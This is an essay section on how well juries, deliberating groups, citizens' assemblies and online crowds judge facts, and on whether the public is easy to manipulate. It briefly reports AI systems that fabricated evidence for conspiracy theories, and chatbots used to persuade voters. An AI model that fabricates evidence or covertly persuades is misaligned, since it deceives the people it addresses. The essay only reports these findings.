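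When a judge and jury disagree, the jury hasn't always got the facts wrong. Juries were much more likely than judges to acquit, and Eisenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because juries demand stronger proof. Complicated evidence explained little of the disagreement. In Kalven and Zeisel's civil cases, which *Decisionmaking About General Damages* summarises, judges and juries agreed as often in difficult cases as in easy ones. If jurors had failed to follow the evidence, they should have disagreed with judges more in the difficult cases.

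### Whether talking helps

Condorcet's theorem assumes that people vote independently. Jurors lose that independence when they discuss a case, and one confident speaker could lead them all to the same mistake. But discussion can also make individuals more accurate, and small groups do much better at logic puzzles when they discuss them.

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested larger groups, averaging about 60 people, with 1,958 visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns. Each person thought about a problem alone for five minutes, then discussed it with their neighbours for ten. On two logic and arithmetic puzzles, most people had the right answer in only 2 of 13 groups before the discussion and in all 13 afterwards.

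The results were more mixed for factual questions. Most people guessed too low when asked how many lifts the Empire State Building has (73), and discussion brought the average closer to the truth in all six groups. When others guessed the number of goals at the 2010 football World Cup (145), discussion nearly halved the typical person's error but neither improved the group averages nor made them consistently worse. The most extreme guesses moved towards the truth, but high and low guesses had already been cancelling out. Nobody in these groups had a political reason to prefer one answer, so the results may not apply to arguments about issues like immigration.

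### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls ask ordinary people to consider public policy under conditions similar to a jury's. Organisers invite a cross-section of the public, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts on different sides, and have moderators run small-group discussions. In a deliberative poll, researchers also survey participants' opinions before and after the event.

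The first deliberative poll brought about 300 people to Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* (2002) that participants learnt facts about crime and politics and changed many of their views. Fishkin reports that the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent.

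Fishkin and colleagues compared more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing five national issues with a control group who did not attend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans who took part moved closer together on policy and disliked each other less afterward. The discussion groups were politically mixed and had moderators, whereas groups of like-minded people often become more extreme.

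It is harder to show that the new opinions are better. Participants probably have better reasons once they know more, but the organisers choose the briefings and the experts, so everyone will miss anything these leave out.

People outside a citizens' assembly also miss its discussions. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. In the referendum that followed, 58 per cent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 per cent it needed. An Irish assembly was closer to public opinion. In 2017, 64 per cent of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and a year later 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

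Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly decline. Climate Assembly UK sent letters to 30,000 households in 2019, and 1,748 people volunteered. The organisers chose 110 of them to match the population in age, education, ethnicity and concern about climate change, among other things. Matching can't correct for everything, since people who give up several weekends to discuss policy may be unusually patient or open to other views. But the volunteers aren't just the people who already dominate politics. In *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* (2010), Michael Neblo and colleagues found that Americans who took little part in ordinary party politics were the most interested in deliberating.

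### Crowds as fact-checkers

Online crowds can judge news without meeting. In an experiment, Allen, Arechar and colleagues had people rate articles supplied by Facebook after reading only the headlines and opening lines. The average rating from a politically balanced group of roughly 10 to 20 people agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

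That is a lower standard than it sounds, because the professionals often disagreed. In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), William Godel and colleagues set a harder test by having people judge 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. No way of combining the public's ratings matched the professionals. The crowd did best when the researchers counted only people who knew a lot about politics. Fresh stories may be harder because nobody has had time to correct them, so a crowd has fewer reliable facts to draw on.

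The social network X uses a crowd to add corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers in its Community Notes programme write notes and rate each other's. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide, so the software looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. The basic version predicts the rating that person $u$ will give to note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

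where $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous the person is. The software estimates the person's viewpoint, $f_u$, and the note's slant, $f_n$, from patterns in the ratings. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and the original rule displayed a note if this reached about 0.4.

Suppose the average rating is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, its slant is 0.5 and its appeal is 0.2, so it stays hidden. If both camps rate another note 0.8, it has no slant and an appeal of 0.5, so it appears.

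The published notes seem fairly good. When Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines in 2024, they judged 97.5 per cent entirely accurate. But the rule is strict, and the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of notes were never published. A true correction stays hidden if one side won't rate it helpful, so the system can fail on the subjects that divide people most.

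Notes also tend to appear late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that people reposted a misleading post 46 per cent less after a note appeared on it. But Yuwei Chuai and colleagues, in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2024), found no clear overall reduction in engagement, probably because misleading posts spread most in the hours before a note appears.

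### Why some crowds do better

Caplan argues that voters make mistakes because a false political belief does almost no harm to the person who holds it. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter who is wrong about immigration will almost always get the same government anyway, whereas underestimating the harm of heavy drinking can ruin a person's life. Jurors have more reason to take care, since one of them can often block a verdict. But low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the people who rated news articles also had little at stake, and their average ratings were still good.

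The supply of information seems to matter more. Juries and citizens' assemblies hear both sides because somebody arranges it. Voters depend on what newspapers and politicians choose to discuss, and even a jury goes wrong if witnesses mislead it.

Small groups can also give more weight to members who know more. Meyen and colleagues had seven groups of three students judge whether a coin was biased after each member had seen different evidence. The groups were more accurate than a simple majority vote of their members would have been, because they listened more to the more confident members. This works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, as it was in that task. Kuhn found no such link when people defended their opinions about crime and unemployment.

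Researchers who ask a crowd to check news can choose equal numbers from each party so that partisan errors roughly cancel out, but errors that both parties share will remain. The gap Caplan found between the public and economists persisted after he controlled for party and ideology, so a politically balanced crowd would probably have been just as wrong about foreign aid.

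## Whether a public that reasons imperfectly is easy to manipulate

People have long blamed public gullibility for political outcomes they dislike. In an essay for the magazine Reason, *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier points out that scholars before the Enlightenment used it to justify keeping the masses out of power, because a demagogue would soon lead them astray. Writers who wanted to give the masses a voice used it too, to explain why they hadn't already revolted. A convenient claim can still be true, so the manipulability argument is worth testing step by step:

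1. Most people reason badly.
2. Therefore, whoever controls the messages people receive can move their beliefs.
3. The movement is large and harmful.
4. Therefore, someone should restrict what people may say, or more competent people should make the decisions.

The claim that the public reasons poorly is partly right. Most people fail the abstract selection task and misread medical statistics, and only a minority of adults do well when they have to weigh several pieces of information. But most people rate true headlines as more accurate than false ones, and many give up a wrong answer after reading a good argument against it.

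### From bad reasoning to easy persuasion

Bad reasoning can make people hard to persuade. Someone whose myside bias leads them to dismiss an honest case for a carbon tax will probably dismiss a dishonest one too.

The table imagines three listeners and gives the number of points out of 100 by which each changes their mind.

| Listener | After a strong argument | After a weak argument | After a convincing forgery |
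|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credulous | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | 10 | 1 | 10 |

People can reason badly without being easy to manipulate. A stubborn listener who rejects strong and weak arguments alike reasons badly, as does a credulous listener who accepts both, but only the credulous one is easy to manipulate. A careful listener who reasons well can still be misled by a forgery.

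The inference from poor reasoning to easy manipulation would still work in practice if most bad reasoners were credulous. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to find evidence of this. In one experiment, as Mercier describes it, participants read statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "a ghoren is a jug", and learnt a second later whether each was true or false. Sometimes they had to press a button on hearing a tone, which distracted them just as the answer appeared. When they had been distracted, they later tended to remember the statement as true, whatever they had been told. Gilbert's team concluded that people automatically believe what they read and need effort to stop believing it.

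Mercier replies that these participants knew nothing about Hopi and had no use for the information that a ghoren is not a jug. In later experiments, people immediately rejected "soft soap is edible" because it conflicted with what they knew. They also initially doubted statements such as "John is a liberal", which would tell them something useful even if false. This is a good answer to the claim that people believe everything by default, but it is less reassuring about subjects where people have no background knowledge, such as a new disease or an unfamiliar investment.

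*Evaluating Information and Misinformation during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a study in which 1,791 people in six countries judged true and false statements about the virus early in the outbreak. The researchers took the statements from the media and attributed them to different people, such as a doctor or a political leader. Participants were vigilant overall, even though the disease was new.

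Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, measured 15 personal characteristics and compared them with how people judged claims about politics and COVID-19 vaccines. People who did worse on tests of reflection and open-minded thinking were also worse at telling true claims from false ones. But none of the 15 characteristics was reliably linked to myside bias or to a general readiness to call claims true, so the less reflective participants were not clearly more credulous.

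A narrower version of the second step has better support. Someone who controls most of what people hear about a subject can mislead them if they have no way to check it. The AI systems that fabricated evidence for conspiracy theories did this for a few minutes, and the Nazi government did it for years. But this version depends on who controls the information, and would also apply to excellent reasoners.

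### Why other people seem gullible

This argument may appeal to people partly because they generally suppose that a persuasive message will influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison described this tendency in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese aircraft dropped leaflets over a unit of Black American soldiers with white officers on Iwo Jima, urging the soldiers not to die in a white man's war. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but their commanders withdrew the unit the next day.

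In *The Third Person Effect*, Monck recounts another of Davison's examples. In two American surveys in 1945, nearly four in five people said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitudes towards Jews in the United States. But in one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse.

*Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* reports that almost 90 per cent of people surveyed in two Midwestern cities thought the media influenced them less than others. Educated people thought others were especially easy to influence. Many of those surveyed probably underestimated the media's effect on themselves, overestimated its effect on others, or both. Ninety per cent of a population could be less influenced than average only if the remaining tenth were extremely suggestible.

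Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, connect this effect to fears about false news. Across their surveys of about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States, 77 per cent thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they themselves were, and 18 per cent thought the opposite. The table gives participants' average agreement that each group can identify false or misleading news, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

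| Who can identify it | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| I can | 5.14 | 5.13 |
| My friends and family can | 4.18 | 4.17 |
| People in general can | 3.47 | 3.27 |

Altay and Acerbi also tested whether fear of misinformation correlated with a dislike of new technology, a belief that the world is dangerous, or a belief that social problems have simple causes. The best predictor of that fear was how much more vulnerable to misinformation people thought others were than themselves. In a second pair of surveys, the people who worried most about misinformation were the most willing to like and share alarming headlines about it.

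The article's title overstates the evidence. The correlation between the gap and the fear was about 0.3, so most of the variation in fear had other sources. The surveys also can't show that low opinions of others cause the fear, since reading about a disinformation campaign might produce both. Altay and Acerbi also acknowledge that some people who thought themselves less vulnerable than others were right.

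Davison suggested that people who expect the media to sway others might want to censor it. *Is the third person effect real* (2016) reanalysed 13 earlier studies with 6,414 participants, along with data from another survey. The media's perceived influence on others predicted people's attitudes to censorship better than the gap between its perceived influence on others and on themselves. But the 335 social media users Yang and Horning surveyed did not support government censorship, even though they thought false news influenced others more than themselves.

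AI may be changing how people see their own vulnerability to misinformation. In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, Fu and Li (2026) found that their 726 respondents recognised that AI-generated misinformation could easily influence them as well as other people.

### When small effects do great harm

Even if most people resist most messages, the exceptions may matter a lot, for example in a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that late campaign contact persuades one voter in 800. At that rate, canvassers could have persuaded 269 people by contacting about 215,000.

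The arithmetic is right, but many small things could have changed the result of an election that close. Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated in *The Butterfly Did It* (2001) that a confusing ballot paper in Palm Beach County led more than 2,000 Democrats to vote for a minor candidate by mistake. A manipulator also can't know beforehand which election will be decided by a few hundred votes, and opponents will be canvassing too. Close elections are a good reason to stop people from cheating, but a campaign that might tip one does not control what the public believes.

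In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier says that an advertisement can shift shoppers between nearly identical brands of toothpaste without anyone being gullible, because the choice hardly matters to them. In Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of the book, the reviewer agrees but adds that manipulators can exploit this responsiveness. That seems right for politics as well, since a voter who sees little difference between two candidates may be as easy to sway as a shopper.

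A few believers can also do serious harm. In 2016 a rumour spread that senior Democrats were running a child sex ring from the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Most believers only talked about it, but one entered the restaurant with an assault rifle and shot open a locked door, which led to a computer closet (Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*).

Diseases can make a minority's mistake dangerous for everyone. If each infected person would infect $R_0$ others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak dies out once the immune share exceeds

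$$1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

For measles, $R_0$ is around 15, so about 93 per cent of people need to be immune. In a town where 95 per cent are immune, a false rumour that leads another 4 per cent to refuse the vaccine lowers immunity to 91 per cent. Measles can then spread, including to babies too young to be vaccinated, although 96 per cent of the town ignored the rumour. This is the pessimist's strongest reply, because it requires neither a gullible majority nor a large average effect.

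Another worry is that people's defences evolved when they mostly heard from people they knew and could hold to account, but now they hear from countless strangers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared this to diet, where instincts that once led people to nutritious food now lead them to crisps designed by food scientists. Mercier accepted that the modern environment is strange but thought people cope with it fairly well, since even most overweight people eat only about 10 per cent too much. But a small daily surplus is enough to make someone seriously overweight, so the comparison supports Wiblin's point more than Mercier's. A small but steady error about whom to trust could do similar damage over the years.

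Mercier thinks the main problem today is that people reject true information. Those who refuse vaccines or believe that an election was stolen have usually heard the correct account and dismissed it. Sacha Altay likewise told PsyPost that people are "often too stubborn and fail to trust reliable sources enough" (*New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research*).

This rebuts the claim that the public is gullible, but it doesn't show that the public has good judgement. A parent who wrongly rejects a doctor's advice puts the child at as much risk as one who wrongly accepts a quack's. The two errors also tend to occur together. For example, many people who reject the correct account of vaccines have accepted a false one.

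AI affects persuasion mainly by making it cheaper. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments in which chatbots persuaded voters for an estimated $48 to $75 each, compared with $100 for traditional methods, although the traditional methods were easier to scale. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't worried about AI because the scarce resource is people's attention, not the supply of articles. His argument fits the weak results of the hidden chatbot persuasion experiment, though people who ask a chatbot about politics are already giving it their attention.

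### Whether the guardians would do better

Even if false messages do enough harm to justify some response, the manipulability argument still requires guardians who judge better than the people they protect. Judges are a good test of whether such guardians exist, because they have long training and a duty to be impartial.

Lu and Chen (2025), in *Motivated reasoning in the field*, analysed 318,474 opinions by judges on American federal appeals courts from 1891 to 2013. These courts assign cases more or less at random, and the lawyers on each side supply the arguments, so Democratic and Republican appointees should see similar material. Lu and Chen removed names and places from the opinions and trained language models to guess each judge's party from the opening words. The models' score rose towards 0.8 after 1950, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. The judges' choice of precedents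 also predicted their party better than chance, but less well than the opening words did.

Lu and Chen treat this predictability as a measure of motivated reasoning, but that inference is premature. Judges from different parties may sincerely disagree about how to interpret a law, and some judges may share writing habits because the same president appointed them. Tappin and colleagues identified the same problem in experiments on the public, where honest prior beliefs can look like party loyalty.

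Appeals judges usually sit in panels of three. When a panel included judges from both parties, the partisan signal was weaker by about 0.03 in the prose and 0.04 in the citations, and judges dissented slightly more often. They apparently wrote more carefully when a colleague from the other party was there to object.

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan and colleagues gave problems of legal interpretation to 253 judges and 800 members of the public. Both groups were divided along cultural lines on issues such as climate change. The public's answers to the legal problems followed those divisions, but the judges' answers did not. Practising lawyers also showed no such bias, while law students showed nearly as much as the public. Professional training and experience may protect people from bias, at least within their profession.

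That protection seems narrow. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to trial judges in Florida for *Blinking on the Bench* (2007). The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, nearly identical to the average in Frederick's mostly student sample. In the same team's *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), nearly 88 per cent of 167 federal judges thought that at least half of their colleagues had more decisions overturned on appeal than they did.

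Others who might protect the public from manipulation have done no better. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts were more accurate than undergraduates but less accurate than simple statistical rules, and specialists did hardly better than experts from other fields. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues, tested politicians, who would write any law against misinformation. Danish local politicians were given tables comparing public and private services. The politicians made more mistakes when the right answer conflicted with their views on privatisation, and extra evidence made the bias worse.

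Experts do know more than most people about their subjects. Professional fact-checkers outperform crowds on new stories, and doctors know far more than most patients about vaccines. But knowing a subject doesn't make someone an impartial judge of which political opinions the public may hear.

The argument also weakens the case for restricting messages. If whoever controls the messages can control beliefs, a body with the power to restrict messages could control beliefs too. Anyone who accepts that premise should therefore be especially reluctant to create such a body. German radio, for example, slowed the growth of Nazi support under one government and increased it under the next.

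The case for restriction depends partly on whom it would protect. A policy is paternalistic if it overrides people's choices for their own good, such as stopping adults from reading about a useless diet. Stopping a broadcaster from inciting murder is different because it protects other people. *Behind the third-person effect* (2001) reports that paternalistic attitudes were the strongest predictor of support for censorship. The Rwandan and measles examples do not depend on such attitudes, because the victims are not the people who believed the message. These examples support only narrow rules against serious harm to others, not a general power to correct the public's opinions.

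### Who should decide

The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts much of the pessimists' view of voters, but his argument does not depend on voters being easy to manipulate. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that people have a right not to be governed incompetently, just as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence. One person's bad vote has almost no effect, but voters collectively impose their decisions on everyone, including people who voted wisely. Brennan therefore takes the idea of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, seriously. He would keep free political speech and contested elections, so his conclusion does not support censorship.

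A crude epistocracy would give the vote only to people who passed a test. One objection is that those who passed would be richer and better educated than the public, and might neglect everyone else. Brennan discusses a version meant to avoid this problem, in which everybody votes, answers some basic political questions and gives details such as income, sex and ethnicity. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had answered the questions correctly, and that estimate decides the election.

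Brennan's argument for epistocracy assumes that political knowledge improves people's choices and that nobody could rig the test. Caplan found that educated people's views on the economy are closer to those of economists, which supports the first assumption. But Stolp and colleagues found that politically knowledgeable Germans were slightly more biased, and Brennan himself calls many informed voters "hooligans", who follow politics like fans of a football team, so selecting for knowledge could give them more power. The second assumption looks weaker still, since officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. Brennan replies that an epistocracy need only work better than democracy does, and he suggests trying it on a small scale. That is reasonable, but nobody has yet run such a trial for a national government.

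In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that, despite people's individual limitations, a large and varied group can make better decisions than a few experts because its members think about problems differently. Her example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury moves from near-certain conviction to acquittal. Two of the jurors help change the verdict, though neither could have settled the case alone. One grew up in a slum and knows how people hold a switchblade, and the other, an older man, notices marks on a witness's nose that glasses would leave.

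Landemore also draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, each person improves a solution until they get stuck, and then someone who thinks differently continues from there. The best individuals tend to get stuck in similar places, so under certain conditions a random group beats a group of the best. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that those conditions already contain most of the conclusion, and that the theorem has little bearing on real groups.

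The experiments on group discussion support Landemore's argument better than the theorem does, but they also show that discussion works best when one person can prove the answer to another, which is rare in politics. Her argument also requires ordinary people's mistakes to differ enough for others to correct them, and Caplan found that many people made the same mistakes about foreign aid and immigration. Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) proposes giving real power to assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, who would have time to hear evidence. This might correct some shared mistakes that a referendum would not, provided that the organisers don't share them too.

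### Improving what people hear

Both proposals leave open where the information comes from, and the philosopher Neil Levy thinks this matters more than people's reasoning. He calls beliefs "bad" when they conflict with what the relevant experts think, even though the evidence or the experts' opinion is widely available. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), he argues that people usually form such beliefs reasonably. No one person can check the evidence on climate change, so everyone relies on cues about who is trustworthy and what others believe. Levy calls these cues higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust a source or an opinion. Someone whose friends doubt climate change, and who sees apparent experts doubting it on television, may be responding sensibly to misleading cues.

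Levy would therefore make the cues more reliable. For example, broadcasters could stop presenting a fringe view as one half of an even debate, and scientists could make it harder for fake journals to pass as real ones. In *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence* (2019), he argues that a university's invitation gives the audience evidence that a speaker is worth hearing. An opponent can answer the speaker's arguments but can't easily rebut that evidence, so a university may have good reason not to invite someone.

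Levy also defends nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, against the charge of paternalism. When an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out, many take this as a recommendation. Levy thinks the nudge works by giving them a reason to stay enrolled, so using it respects their ability to think.

All of this requires people to follow cues about reliability and somebody to know which cues are misleading. The evidence on the first point is mixed. Fake journalists did better when they placed stories in established outlets, but Claidière's participants stuck to their answers to a logic puzzle when told that most people disagreed. People probably rely on such cues more for questions they can't work out themselves. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, note that Levy also draws on results like Kahan's on numeracy,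 which have replicated poorly, though his main argument doesn't depend on them. Deciding which cues mislead is harder because it again requires guardians, even if they are editors and universities rather than government censors.

Mercier would put more effort into helping true information get through. With Alberto Acerbi and Altay, he made a simple case for this in *Fighting Misinformation or Fighting for Information?* (2022). Suppose that 5 per cent of the stories people see are false, and that they believe 60 per cent of the true stories and 30 per cent of the false ones. Subtracting the false stories believed from the true ones believed, as shares of all stories, gives

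$$0.95 \times 0.60 - 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.555$$

This figure would rise to 0.574 if people believed slightly more of the true stories (62 per cent), but only to 0.570 if they stopped believing any false ones.

The calculation gives every story equal weight, although some matter more than others, and it assumes that most news is true. Altay and Acerbi accept that fear of misinformation is justified in countries where misinformation is common. More trust in the news would do harm where the government owns the broadcasters and lies.

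Mercier's remedy therefore requires trustworthy sources. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance* describes the newspaper press as a system for checking claims on readers' behalf, and argues that such institutions are now poorly suited to online communication. Mercier's essay for Reason likewise says that persuading people of surprising truths takes carefully maintained trust, demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. A newspaper that needs readers to believe an unwelcome report during an epidemic must already have earned their trust through years of reporting accurately and admitting its mistakes.
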